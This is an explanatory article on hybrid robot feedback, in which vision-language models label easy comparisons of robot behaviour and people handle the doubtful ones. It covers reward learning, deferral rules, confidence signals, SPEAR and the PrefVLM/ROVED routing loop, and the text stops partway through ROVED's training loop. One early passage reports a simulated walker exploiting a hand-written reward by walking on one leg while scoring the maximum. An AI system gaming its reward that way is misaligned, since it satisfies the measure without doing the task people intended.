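# Hybrid robot feedback: letting a vision-language model label the easy comparisons and asking people about the rest

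## What is hybrid robot feedback, and why combine a model with people?

Hybrid robot feedback is a way of teaching robots in which an AI model and people share the work of judging the robot's behaviour. They compare two short pieces of behaviour at a time and choose the one that better serves a task. The AI model is a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, and it handles most of the comparisons cheaply. People handle the ones where the model seems unreliable, or they check the model's choices and correct mistakes. A second network learns from all these choices to score behaviour, and the robot practises until its scores are high.

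Suppose a simulated arm has to open a drawer. In one clip the gripper hooks the handle and the drawer slides out. In another the gripper hovers above the drawer and nothing moves. A person can pick the better clip within seconds. Alternatively, a program can send frames from both clips to a vision-language model with the words "to open the drawer" and record which clip the model picks. Either way, the learning system receives a label favouring the clip where the drawer moved. Paying a person to judge such an easy pair would be a waste. If the drawer had moved three centimetres in one clip and four in the other, the model's answer would be much less reliable, and a hybrid scheme would ask a person instead.

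### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, so somebody must write down what earns reward. Written rewards often produce unintended behavior. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated walker on a benchmark's hand-written reward, and it learned to walk on one leg while achieving the maximum score. When they replaced that reward with 200 human comparisons, the walker learned to use both legs.

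The approach, preference-based reinforcement learning, is older than PEBBLE. Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled it up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task and showed them pairs of one- to two-second clips. The contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on an average comparison, and the experiments with real people needed 30 minutes to 5 hours of their time.

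Formally, a segment $\sigma$ is a short run of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, for example 50 time steps. A teacher compares $\sigma^0$ with $\sigma^1$ and returns a label $y$: $(1,0)$ if $\sigma^0$ is better, $(0,1)$ if $\sigma^1$ is better, $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie. The reward model $\hat r_\psi$, a network with parameters $\psi$, gives every time step a number. Adding these numbers up over each segment gives two sums, $S_0$ for $\sigma^0$ and $S_1$ for $\sigma^1$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the two sums into a probability that the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$:

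$$P_\psi[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_0)}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the sums. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. The probability is 50% when the sums are equal, 73% when they differ by 1, and 95% when they differ by 3.

Training then adjusts $\psi$ to make the recorded labels probable. If $P_1$ stands for the probability above, training minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the dataset $\mathcal D$ of labelled comparisons:

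$$\mathcal L = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{\mathcal D}\Big(y(1)\ln P_1 + y(0)\ln(1-P_1)\Big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the clip with the moving drawer a 95% chance of being preferred. A label that agrees adds about 0.05 to the loss, while a wrong label, in favour of the hovering gripper, adds about 3. Because the loss is logarithmic, a wrong label changes the reward model most when the model was confident and right. Christiano and colleagues limited the penalty from any one label by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time.

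The papers on the two main hybrid schemes both omit the logarithm from the printed loss. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first scheme, PrefVLM, and *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) followed it with ROVED. The omission is probably a misprint, because both papers call the formula a cross-entropy loss and build on PEBBLE, whose loss has the logarithm. If someone implemented the formula as printed, a label would produce almost no correction where the reward model was confidently wrong.

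In PEBBLE, the reward model and the policy (the robot's rule for choosing actions) learn in alternation:

1. The robot explores with no task at all, collecting reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. A robot that merely flails produces clips that are hard to judge.
2. The system draws pairs of segments from the robot's stored experience, a teacher labels them, and the reward model trains on all labels so far.
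3. The system rescores the entire stored experience with the updated reward model, since the old scores are now out of date.
4. The policy trains on the rescored experience and generates new behaviour, and the loop returns to step 2.

Training a robot from comparisons can require many hours of labelling. For Drawer Open, a task from the Meta-World collection of simulated manipulation problems, Lee and colleagues allowed PEBBLE either 25,000 or 50,000 comparisons. At the contractors' pace of 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, a person would need between 21 and 35 hours of uninterrupted judging to label 25,000 of them, for one training run on one task. A program gave the labels in the PEBBLE benchmarks, but where people would do the labelling, a model teacher (a vision-language model that labels in place of a person) is meant to reduce those hours.

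### Two kinds of model teacher

The cheaper kind is a vision-language embedding model, or VLE. CLIP is the best-known example. A VLE has one encoder for text and one for images, and both produce vectors in a shared space. The similarity between the task description $l$ and the camera image $o_t$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$r_t^{\text{vle}} = \frac{\langle F_L(l), F_I(o_t)\rangle}{\lVert F_L(l)\rVert\,\lVert F_I(o_t)\rVert}$$

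PrefVLM and ROVED compare two segments by adding up this similarity over all the images in each and choosing the segment with the higher sum. (The PrefVLM paper prints this rule with the two labels swapped; the ROVED paper prints it correctly.) For the drawer, the method relies on images of an open drawer lying closer to the text than images of a closed one, which is only roughly true. In the PrefVLM paper, Ghosh and colleagues plotted the similarity along an expert's door-opening run, and it partly followed the door's progress, with a lot of noise. When the ROVED experiments used two VLEs, LIV and DecisionNCE, alone as reward functions, neither reached meaningful success. The PrefVLM paper calls these models "VLMs", which is confusing because most readers now take a VLM to be a model that can answer questions.

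A generative VLM, such as Gemini, can compare two images and judge which better achieves a goal. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) started the use of such models as preference teachers for robot control from images. The VLM first describes each of two images and discusses whether they differ with respect to a goal, such as "to open the drawer". A second prompt includes that discussion and asks, "Is the goal better achieved in Image 1 or Image 2?" The VLM replies 0 for the first image, 1 for the second, or -1 if it is unsure or sees no difference, and the system discards every pair that gets -1. Skipping the discussion stage lowered the robot's success rate on three of four tasks.

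Asking for a comparison also worked better than asking for a score. On the drawer task, most of the VLM's raw scores were 0, and the reward model trained on them probably learned to predict 0 everywhere. With up to 20,000 comparisons per task, RL-VLM-F matched or beat training on labels from the simulator's true reward on six of seven tasks. However, the set-up favoured the VLM. For the Meta-World tasks, Wang and colleagues moved the camera to centre the target object, started the gripper close to it, and made the robot transparent in the images.

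Wang and colleagues sorted image pairs by how far apart they were in true task progress. As the gap grew, the VLM was right more often, and both wrong and unsure answers became rarer. If errors are concentrated among the close pairs, a hybrid scheme that can identify those pairs can ask people about them.

Vision-language models can mislabel many comparisons. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini the first, middle and last frames of each segment and checked its labels against the simulator. About 70% were correct on Drawer Open, Sweep Into and Door Open, and 81% on Plate Slide. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rank three to five images in one call, and their best configuration reached a mean final success rate of 86%. That figure measures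 the trained robot's performance and can't be compared with Gemini's label accuracy, because a robot can learn a task well from labels that are often wrong.

The two kinds of model teacher differ greatly in speed. In the ROVED paper, Ghosh and colleagues report about 5 seconds per query for a generative VLM and under 0.009 seconds per label for a VLE. They describe the gap as more than three orders of magnitude, although these times only imply a factor of at least about 550. Luu and colleagues needed about 10 hours for 10,000 comparisons, or 3.6 seconds each. So a generative VLM takes about as long per comparison as Christiano's contractors did. It saves wages and can run overnight, but it saves little time unless many queries run in parallel. This is why ROVED has a VLE do most of the labelling and uses even a generative VLM sparingly.

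### Who gives the "human" labels

Papers on hybrid feedback call the expensive labeller an oracle. It can be a person, a generative VLM, or a scripted teacher, which is a program that answers using the simulator's true reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) explains that scripted teachers are common because a benchmark has to evaluate candidate algorithms quickly, and relying on real people makes that impractical. PEBBLE did use human trainers for some demonstrations, such as a backflip taught with 50 comparisons, but the trainers were its own authors.

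*RIME* (2024), a paper on learning from noisy labels, gives exact definitions of three common scripted teachers:

- The "oracle" teacher always prefers the segment with the larger sum of true rewards. (This is a narrower use of the word than in the hybrid papers.)
- The "equal" teacher returns a tie when the two sums differ by less than a threshold $\delta = \frac{H}{T} R_{\text{avg}}\,\epsilon_{\text{adapt}}$. Here $H$ is the segment length, $T$ the episode length, $R_{\text{avg}}$ the current policy's average return, and $\epsilon_{\text{adapt}}$ a constant set to 0.1.
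- The "mistake" teacher flips the correct label with a fixed probability $\epsilon$, regardless of whether the comparison is easy or hard.

People judge video clips differently from a scripted teacher, which can rank two clips by a difference in reward that nobody could see. People may also weigh the moments in a clip unevenly. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) argue in *Preference Transformer* that remarkable moments sway human judges and that earlier events affect how they rate later ones, whereas a scripted teacher gives every step equal weight. They built a reward model that allows for this and trained it on real human labels. On a set of maze-navigation tasks, agents trained with it scored 49 on average, against 20 with the standard kind of reward model trained on the same labels. This suggests that people do weigh clips unevenly but doesn't prove it, because a more powerful network might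 have helped with any labels.

The true reward can also describe the task poorly, and a scripted teacher then passes on its flaws as if they were human preferences. In Meta-World's Sweep Into, where the arm has to push a cube into a hole, the official reward gives credit for grasping the cube, which pushing does not require. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is why their VLM-taught robot outperformed one taught from the official reward.

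*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) provides some direct evidence that the choice of teacher changes results. It compares several learning methods with both human and scripted labels. One baseline did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones, while two other methods performed similarly with both. The paper concludes that human and scripted preferences "should not be treated interchangeably".

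The meaning of a saving in "human" effort depends on who or what gave the labels. If the oracle that gave them was a script, the experiment counted calls to a program, and converting that count into hours of human work assumes that people would have answered the same comparisons equally well. This assumption is less safe for hybrid schemes, because they send the oracle the difficult comparisons, which a script still answers perfectly but a person may be guessing at. The PrefVLM paper refers to human feedback throughout. The ROVED paper says that the oracle may be a human or a VLM but does not state who or what labelled its main runs. In a separate experiment it names Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle, so the saving there is in API calls.

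### Deferral before labelling, correction after it

Hybrid schemes use people at one of two points. PrefVLM and ROVED use them before the label is final, an approach called deferral. A VLE proposes a label for every comparison, a filter picks out the doubtful ones, and a limited number of those go to a person, the oracle. Because the oracle never sees the comparisons that the filter lets through, these methods need fewer oracle labels, by about half according to the PrefVLM paper and by 50 to 80% according to the ROVED paper. For the same reason, a wrong label that passes the filter goes into the reward model without anyone checking it.

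The alternative is to let the model label everything and have people correct the result. The published robot examples mostly concern descriptions of what happens in a recording, but the same division of labour applies to comparisons. *SSC* (2026), a study of labelling for two-armed robots, has a panel of vision-language models vote on which arm performs an action and whether both arms handle the same object, and takes the majority answer as a candidate label. A human reviewer then checks every candidate against the video and corrects it if it is wrong. Because every label is reviewed, the scheme saves effort only to the extent that checking a label is quicker than producing one.

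How often a VLM mislabels data depends heavily on what it is asked to label. For *Action Intent as a Bridge* (2026), which uses videos of people to train robots, professional annotators audited random samples of a VLM's uncorrected labels. They found that 96.4% of 500 labels marking a grasp were right, compared with 82.4% of 500 labels marking a movement. Checking movement labels would therefore turn up about five times as many mistakes as checking the same number of grasp labels.

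## How can a scheme decide which comparisons to send to a person?

A scheme that uses deferral should ask a person whenever the answer is worth more than the question costs. Four quantities decide this for any single comparison. Let $p$ be the chance that the model teacher's label is right, $L$ the cost of a wrong label in the training data, $c$ the cost of asking, and $h$ the chance that the person gets this comparison wrong. Keeping the model's label has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$. Asking costs $c$ whatever the answer, plus $hL$ on average, because people make mistakes too. The scheme should therefore defer when

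$$(1-p)L > c + hL$$

or, after rearranging, when $p < 1 - h - c/L$.

Suppose a wrong label is as bad as asking a person 20 questions, and people get 5% of comparisons wrong. The scheme should then ask a person whenever the model has less than a 90% chance of being right. If people get 25% wrong, the threshold falls to 70%. If they get 45% wrong, it falls to 50% and the scheme should never ask, because it could instead flip any label that is less than 50% likely to be right.

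Nobody knows $L$ exactly, but a scheme can avoid estimating it by fixing the number of questions it will ask. It then ranks comparisons by $1-p-h$, the expected number of errors that one question removes, and sends the top-ranked ones to a person. This works even if the estimates of $p$ are numerically wrong, as long as they are lower for the model's wrong labels than for its right ones, a property known as discrimination. A fixed threshold also needs calibration, which means, for example, that about 80% of the labels with an estimated 80% chance of being right should turn out right.

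### The reject option and learning to defer

A similar rule appeared earlier in pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described the optimum rule for when a classifier should reject an input instead of risking an error. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the penalty for rejecting, $c(x)$, varies from input to input. The classifier rejects when the probability of the most likely class is no more than $1 - c(x)$. Setting $c(x) = h + c/L$ turns this into the deferral rule above.

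Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the reject function, which describes how often the classifier rejects at each threshold. A robot labelling scheme could use this to work out how many wrong labels a threshold lets through, but only if the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A robot scheme might likewise need separate thresholds for "the first clip is better" and "the second clip is better" if its VLM favours one position.

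Chow's setting stops when the classifier rejects an input. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) includes the decision-maker who handles the input next, and trains the model to improve the output of the two together. It calls this learning to defer and shows that it generalises learning to reject. In the rule, $h$, the person's chance of being wrong, now varies between comparisons. Suppose the VLM has a 40% chance of being wrong on each of two comparisons, with $c/L$ at 0.05 as before. In the first, the VLM saw only three frames and missed the moment when the drawer moved, while a person watching the clip will be wrong perhaps 2% of the time. Asking is clearly worthwhile, since 0.40 is far more than 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. In the second, the drawers are open by nearly the same amount and people are wrong 40% of the time. The scheme should keep the VLM's label, because 0.40 is less than 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45.

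Later work made this trainable. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use samples of the expert's decisions to train a classifier together with a rejector, which decides when to defer. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) penalizes the system by $\alpha$ when the expert is wrong and by a constant $\beta$ for every consultation. With $\alpha = L$ and $\beta = c$, the average penalty is $c + hL$, the right-hand side of the deferral rule.

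Robot schemes use only part of this theory. A survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), separates methods that train the predictor and the rejector together from methods that train one after the other. Schemes that use an off-the-shelf VLM belong to the second group, because the predictor already exists and only the rejector, which decides when to ask a person, still has to be designed.

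### A worked example

Suppose a model labels 10,000 comparisons and gets 80% right, leaving 2,000 wrong labels. Suppose also that people are right 95% of the time and the budget lets them label 2,000 of the comparisons. At the 3 to 5 seconds per comparison that Christiano's contractors needed, this would take 1.7 to 2.8 hours. How much their answers improve the labels depends almost entirely on which 2,000 comparisons they see.

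If the model's confidence is uninformative, the fifth of comparisons sent to people is effectively random. It contains 400 of the model's 2,000 errors, leaving 1,600 in the labels that nobody checks. People add 100 errors of their own, for a total of 1,700. If the fifth sent to people contains half the model's errors, 1,000 remain and the total is 1,100. If the model's confidence ranks the comparisons perfectly, all of its errors go to people, and only the 100 human errors remain.

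| Deferred comparisons | Model errors that remain | Total wrong, people 95% right | Total wrong, people 75% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 1,600 | 1,700 | 2,100 |
| A fifth holding half the model's errors | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,500 |
| A fifth holding all the model's errors | 0 | 100 | 500 |

The last column allows for people struggling with the deferred comparisons too. If they are right on only 75% of them, they make 500 mistakes instead of 100. In the middle row, the scheme then needs four questions to remove one error, compared with 2.2 when people are 95% right. (The 2,100 in the top row is too pessimistic, since a random fifth would mostly contain easy comparisons. It does show that asking people who are less accurate than the model makes the data worse.)

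Some evidence from text suggests that human accuracy falls in this way. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) had language models judge which of two chatbot answers was better, and collected three to five human judgments for each pair. On average, 90% of people sided with the majority on pairs where the models were confident, compared with 82% on pairs where the models abstained. A drop of that size would make deferral less valuable but wouldn't eliminate its value.

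### What a wrong label costs in learning

The example counts wrong labels, but the quantity that matters is the harm they do to the robot's learning. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, measured this by fixing the label accuracy in advance. Their robot already receives a sparse true reward, which is 1 when the object is at its goal and 0 otherwise. It seldom reaches the goal by chance, so they use preference labels to train a second network, the potential $\Phi(s)$, which estimates how close a state is to success. When the robot moves from state $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

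$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Earlier theory guarantees that adding $F$ doesn't change which policies are optimal, however bad $\Phi$ is.

The accuracy experiment used a scripted teacher in place of the VLM. The script compares how far the object is from its goal and, if there is no difference, how far the gripper is from the object. It flipped each label with probability $1-a$, where $a$ is the label accuracy. The experiment included 20 runs of Meta-World's door-opening task at each setting. The robot learned faster with more accurate labels, and it began to improve on the sparse reward at $a = 0.6$. When accuracy was below 0.5, the robot tended to do worse than the sparse baseline early in training because the labels steered it away from the goal, but it eventually learned the task even when every label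 was wrong.

In this design, a wrong label slows training but doesn't ruin the final policy. This is probably close to the smallest value that $L$ can take, because the robot also trains on the true reward, which corrects its mistakes. PEBBLE-style training has no such safeguard because the robot trains only on the learned reward. Müller and Kudenko saw a hint of this difference when they added RL-VLM-F's learned reward directly to the sparse reward instead of converting it into a potential. The unconverted reward interfered with learning on three of five tasks, where the shaped version helped. Random flips may also understate the harm from a real VLM, which can make the same mistake on every similar pair of images, so that other labels don't cancel it out.

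A third option is to discard doubtful comparisons. Another of their experiments varied the number of VLM labels in each batch from 5 to 40. Five gave the worst results, but 10, 20 and 40 gave similar ones. When labels are this plentiful, losing some of them does little harm, so discarding a doubtful comparison may be better than trusting the model or asking a person.

### Signals that a label may be wrong

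A scheme can't observe $p$, so it has to estimate it from some signal. The signals below all concern the model's error and none estimates $h$, so a scheme that relies on them alone assumes that people are about equally good at all the comparisons it sends them.

With a VLE, the cheapest signal is the score margin, the absolute difference between the two segments' summed similarities to the task text:

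$$m = \Big|\sum_t r_t^{\text{vle}}(\sigma^1) - \sum_t r_t^{\text{vle}}(\sigma^0)\Big|$$

A scheme can send a person the comparisons where the two segments' similarity sums are close. This requires no extra computation, and a small margin between the sums suggests a doubtful label. However, the margin has no natural scale, so a cut-off that works for drawer tasks may be useless for button tasks. This method also misses cases where the similarity itself is misleading. If the arm blocks the camera's view of the drawer in one segment, the two sums could differ widely for a reason unrelated to the task.

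A more direct signal from a generative VLM is the token probability. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, so if the prompt asks for "0" or "1", a program can take the larger of the two digits' probabilities as the confidence. This number is often too high. In Jung and colleagues' tests on text, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human majority on 72% of pairs from one benchmark, AlpacaEval, but its token probabilities differed from the actual rate of agreement by 22 percentage points on average. The probabilities also separated correct labels from wrong ones poorly. A randomly chosen correct label had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the small model Mistral-7B the figure was 46%, slightly worse than chance. With RL-VLM-F's two-stage prompt, the discussion largely determines the digit that follows,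 so that digit's probability will probably be close to 1 even if the discussion is wrong.

A scheme can also ask the model how confident it is. This works with any commercial service, including those that don't provide token probabilities, but it was the weaker signal in the same tests. GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence ranked a correct label above a wrong one only 55% of the time.

Stated probabilities were more useful in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), where the uncertainty was about what a user wanted. GPT-4 received text descriptions of scenes in which a user had behaved differently, listed hidden preferences that might explain the difference, and gave each a probability. If the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, exceeded 1.0, the robot asked the user. Entropy was higher on tasks that depended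 on personal taste, such as fetching a favourite food, than on tasks that common sense could settle, such as sweeping around a hot stove. Policies learned with preferences that 12 participants supplied in words outperformed those that relied on GPT-4's best guess. This is evidence that stated probabilities can be used to detect an ambiguous question, which is different from detecting a wrong answer. A comparison between two clips would also need a lower threshold, since the entropy of two outcomes can't exceed 1 bit.

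The simplest signal is abstention, where a comparison goes to a person whenever the VLM answers that it can't tell. This requires no extra query, but it misses every error the model makes when it doesn't abstain. How often a model abstains also varies greatly with the model and the prompt. The small VLM that Müller and Kudenko used for Meta-World never abstained in 10,000 button-pressing comparisons, although about 40% of its answers were wrong, so a scheme that relied on abstention would have sent none of those comparisons to a person.

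#### Asking more than once

Several signals come from repeating the question. For example, the program can show the same two clips in the opposite order and keep the label only if the VLM picks the same clip both times. This doubles the number of queries but catches position bias, which can be severe. Müller and Kudenko's Meta-World model picked the second image at least 80% of the time. Swapping the order doesn't catch errors in reading the images, such as taking a closed drawer for an open one, because the VLM can make the same error in both orders.

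Alternatively, the program can ask the identical question several times with some randomness in the model's output and measure how much the answers differ. Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, did this on real footage from a mobile rubbish bin in a university café. Gemini watched short clips five times each and judged whether a person wanted the robot to come over. The uncertainty was

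$$u = 1 - \frac{n_{\max}}{5}$$

where $n_{\max}$ is the number of samples that gave the most common answer. When $u$ was too high, the robot neither approached nor left but kept probing for a clearer signal, so it deferred to a later moment rather than to a person. Among 108 clips in which somebody's gaze had shifted, the method flagged 22, and an expert judged that probing was appropriate in 10 of them. A second method, which had the VLM look for contradictions among its five analyses and check them against the video, flagged 11 clips, 5 of them appropriately.

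Those results look poor, but they don't quite show how well the flags would work for deferral. The expert counted a flag as a mistake when the person in the clip had given a clear signal, yet a clip that any human finds clear is an excellent one to send to a human if the VLM's answers vary on it. The study doesn't report how often the VLM's majority answer was wrong on flagged and unflagged clips. Bu and colleagues describe the measure as a heuristic and warn that it isn't a calibrated probability.

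Different models are less likely to share a mistake than repeated samples of one model, which is why a scheme might take votes from a panel. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. All three agree on 52% of comparisons, and only 1.5% of the unanimous labels are wrong. If the three always make the same errors, they agree on everything and 20% of the unanimous labels are wrong. Real models fall somewhere in between because they learn from similar images and text. Agreement alone isn't enough to tell where they fall, so someone has to check a sample of the unanimous labels.

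Jung and colleagues approximated a panel of annotators with one model by putting a few labelled examples from one human annotator into the prompt, repeating this for five annotators, and averaging the resulting probabilities. GPT-4-turbo's calibration error on AlpacaEval fell from 22 to about 10 percentage points, and its ranking figure rose from 64% to 72%. Examples with random labels gave much of the improvement, so part of the gain came from averaging over different prompts rather than from imitating different people.

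#### Using a second network

The reward model can help check the VLM's labels without more VLM queries. After some training, it makes its own prediction for each comparison, and if it gives the VLM's label a low probability, one of the two is wrong. PrefVLM and ROVED both put thresholds on this disagreement. The check is unreliable at the start, when the reward model has learned almost nothing. It also misses systematic errors, because if the VLM keeps mislabelling the same situation, the reward model learns to make the same mistake. When a behaviour is new, the reward model can also give a correct label as low a probability as a wrong one.

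A learned router replaces fixed rules with a small network that predicts whether the model's label will match a person's. Its inputs can include the margin, the abstention rate, the images and other data. Its main weakness is that it needs comparisons labelled by both the model and people, including ones the model labelled confidently. If people see only deferred comparisons, the router never learns about the model's confident mistakes. People must therefore check a random sample of the labels the scheme would otherwise keep, which uses part of the human labelling budget. Researchers on learning to defer have faced related problems. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method for training when some of the expert's labels are missing and for controlling how much work each expert receives.

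### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Once a scheme has a signal, it needs a threshold. Jung and colleagues choose theirs using a small calibration set of human-labelled comparisons, about 500 in their main experiments. They start with a very strict threshold and count how often the model's confident labels differ from the human ones. They calculate an upper bound on the true error rate to allow for sampling error. For example, if 10 of 200 confident labels are wrong, the observed error is 5%, but the 90% upper bound is just under 8%. They relax the threshold step by step and stop before the bound exceeds the permitted error. If the first model isn't confident enough, the comparison goes to a stronger model with its own threshold.

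On a benchmark of text summaries with a target of 90% agreement, this procedure met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. It labelled 56% of the comparisons, and a hybrid scheme would send the other 44% to people. Using GPT-4's confidence without adjustment, with a cut-off of 0.9, met the target in only 42% of the splits.

At the contractors' pace, a robot version would need between 25 and 42 minutes of human labelling for each calibration set. A bigger problem is that the guarantee assumes later comparisons come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues found that the guarantee still held after a moderate change, when they calibrated on answers from some chatbots and tested on answers from others. A robot's behaviour changes much more during training, from flailing to opening drawers to slightly different widths, so a threshold set in the first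 hour could be far too lenient by the last. Fresh calibration sets would fix this but require more human labelling.

### How SPEAR chooses its comparisons

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, built a learned selector for robot images. It decides which comparisons to send to a generative VLM, and the system discards any on which the VLM abstains, so people do no labelling at all. But its central component, a prediction of whether the VLM will be able to answer, is one that a hybrid scheme could use to route comparisons to people. For each candidate pair $\xi$ of segments $a$ and $b$, it works as follows:

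1. The VLM's vision encoder turns each segment into a vector, $\mathbf e^a$ and $\mathbf e^b$. The selector computes their absolute difference, their element-by-element product and the cosine of the angle between them. These features capture broad differences, such as an open drawer against a closed one.
2. The encoder also produces a grid of vectors for the parts of each image. Cross-attention matches every part of one image to the most similar parts of the other, and the selector records the mean and maximum of the remaining differences and of the matches. These features pick up small details, such as whether the gripper is slightly open.
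3. A small network takes both sets of features and outputs $D(\xi)$, the probability that the VLM will answer rather than abstain. It trains on the VLM's responses to all earlier queries, and continues to train as the robot's behaviour changes.
4. Temperature scaling corrects the network's overconfidence. It divides the network's raw output by a number $T$ before converting it into a probability. With $T = 2$, for instance, a raw output of 2 gives 73% instead of 88%. The system refits $T$ regularly on a window of recent queries.
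5. The selector multiplies $D(\xi)$ by the information gain, an estimate of how much an answer would teach the reward model:

$$\text{score}(\xi) = D(\xi)\,\Big(\mathbb H[y \mid \xi] - \mathbb E_{\theta}\,\mathbb H[y \mid \xi, \theta]\Big)$$

6. From the high-scoring pairs it chooses a varied batch, so that the VLM doesn't receive forty versions of the same question.

In the formula, $\mathbb H$ is entropy and $\theta$ ranges over plausible reward models. The difference is large when the reward models' predictions conflict. If one model gives the first clip a 95% chance of being better and another gives it 5%, the information gain is about 0.71 bits. If both give it 50%, the gain is zero because their predictions are the same. If the VLM has only a 30% chance of answering the first question, that question's score drops to 0.21. A less informative question with a gain of 0.4 and a 90% chance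 of an answer then scores higher, at 0.36. Temperature scaling matters here because the gain is multiplied by the chance of an answer. It wouldn't affect a ranking by $D$ alone, since dividing by $T$ leaves the order unchanged.

Wu and colleagues tested the parts separately on the drawer-opening task. They used a simulated VLM because calling a real one for every run would have been too expensive. The simulated VLM abstained and erred at rates matching those they had measured in five real VLMs as the images became easier to tell apart.

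| How the system chose comparisons | Success halfway through training | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.1% | 14.0% |
| By entropy only | 3.3% | 21.0% |
| By answerability only | 21.9% | 69.7% |
| By both | 58.4% | 80.7% |

A standard approach with human teachers is to choose the comparisons about which the reward model is most uncertain, but this barely improved on chance. A VLM often can't answer those comparisons. Choosing comparisons by whether the VLM could answer them accounted for most of the improvement. Combining answerability with uncertainty was clearly better than using answerability alone halfway through training. The advantage was less clear at the end, when the 11-point gap was smaller than the standard deviations across runs (24 points for answerability alone and 13 for the combination).

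The simulated VLM also makes it hard to tell why answerability helps. It answered more often and more accurately as the true rewards of the two segments moved apart, so a selector that avoided abstentions also avoided wrong labels. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in the real VLMs. But $D$ predicts only whether the VLM will answer. If a VLM always answered and was often wrong, $D$ would be high for every comparison, and the selector would be no better than information gain alone.

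The predictor was moderately accurate. Its mean squared error was 0.151, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%. Using only the whole-image features gave an error of 0.154, so the more elaborate local features contributed little. Temperature scaling reduced the error from 0.161 to 0.152.

#### How many of SPEAR's comparisons would people have to answer?

In a second experiment on the same task, Wu and colleagues counted the queries needed to reach 30% success. For this test they switched off another part of SPEAR, a warm-up reward that a VLM writes as code. SPEAR needed 960 queries, with abstentions on 29.6% of them. RL-VLM-F, which draws comparisons at random, needed 1,640, with abstentions on 55.5%. The two methods used almost the same number of usable labels, 676 and 729, so nearly all of the reduction in queries came from asking fewer unanswerable questions rather than from getting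 more informative answers. Total time fell from 13.6 to 9.1 hours, mostly because SPEAR made fewer queries, each of which took about 30 seconds.

Both systems discarded the comparisons they abstained on. If they had sent them to a person instead, SPEAR would have sent about 284 and RL-VLM-F about 910. At 3 to 5 seconds each, that is 14 to 24 minutes of work for SPEAR and 46 to 76 minutes for RL-VLM-F. The real figures could be higher, because these comparisons are harder than average and people may take longer on them. They could also be lower, because the extra labels might have brought the robot to 30% success sooner.

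SPEAR gets fewer abstentions by avoiding close comparisons. This would leave people with less to label, but neither the VLM nor a person would ever label most of the close comparisons, and the count doesn't include those. A hybrid scheme could instead use the same predictor to divide the work, sending the VLM the pairs with a high $D$ and people the pairs with a low $D$ and a high information gain. Wu and colleagues didn't try this, and it would help only if people can answer the pairs that the VLM can't.

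## How do PrefVLM and ROVED route a comparison, step by step?

PrefVLM and ROVED first have a VLE label every comparison, then check the probability the reward model assigns to each label. If the probability is high enough, they train on the label. If it is low, the comparison can be sent to the oracle, unless the probability is below one in a thousand, in which case they reverse the label without asking anyone.

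PrefVLM and ROVED are versions of one algorithm by the same five researchers, who presented ROVED at the robotics conference ICRA 2026. On ROVED's project page, Ghosh and colleagues still ask readers to cite the PrefVLM paper. The steps below follow ROVED, and PrefVLM's differences come after them.

### The training loop

Both schemes keep PEBBLE's training cycle. For the Meta-World tasks, Ghosh and colleagues set up ROVED as follows:

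1. The robot takes 1,000 random steps, then 5,000 steps of PEBBLE's task-free exploration. Nobody labels anything during these 6,000 steps.
2. The oracle labels 250 comparisons. Both the reward model and the VLE train on them.
3. Every 3,000 steps from then on, the system draws 128 pairs of 50-step segments from the robot's stored experience. The VLE labels all 128, and they join a growing pool of labelled pairs.
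4. A filter sorts the pool, old pairs included, into labels to keep, labels to flip and uncertain labels.
5. The oracle labels some of the uncertain pairs, up to 25% of the batch size, or 32 per round.
6. The VLE trains on the oracle's labels. The reward model trains on the kept, flipped and oracle labels together.
7. The system rescores the stored experience with the new reward model, and the robot practises until the next round.

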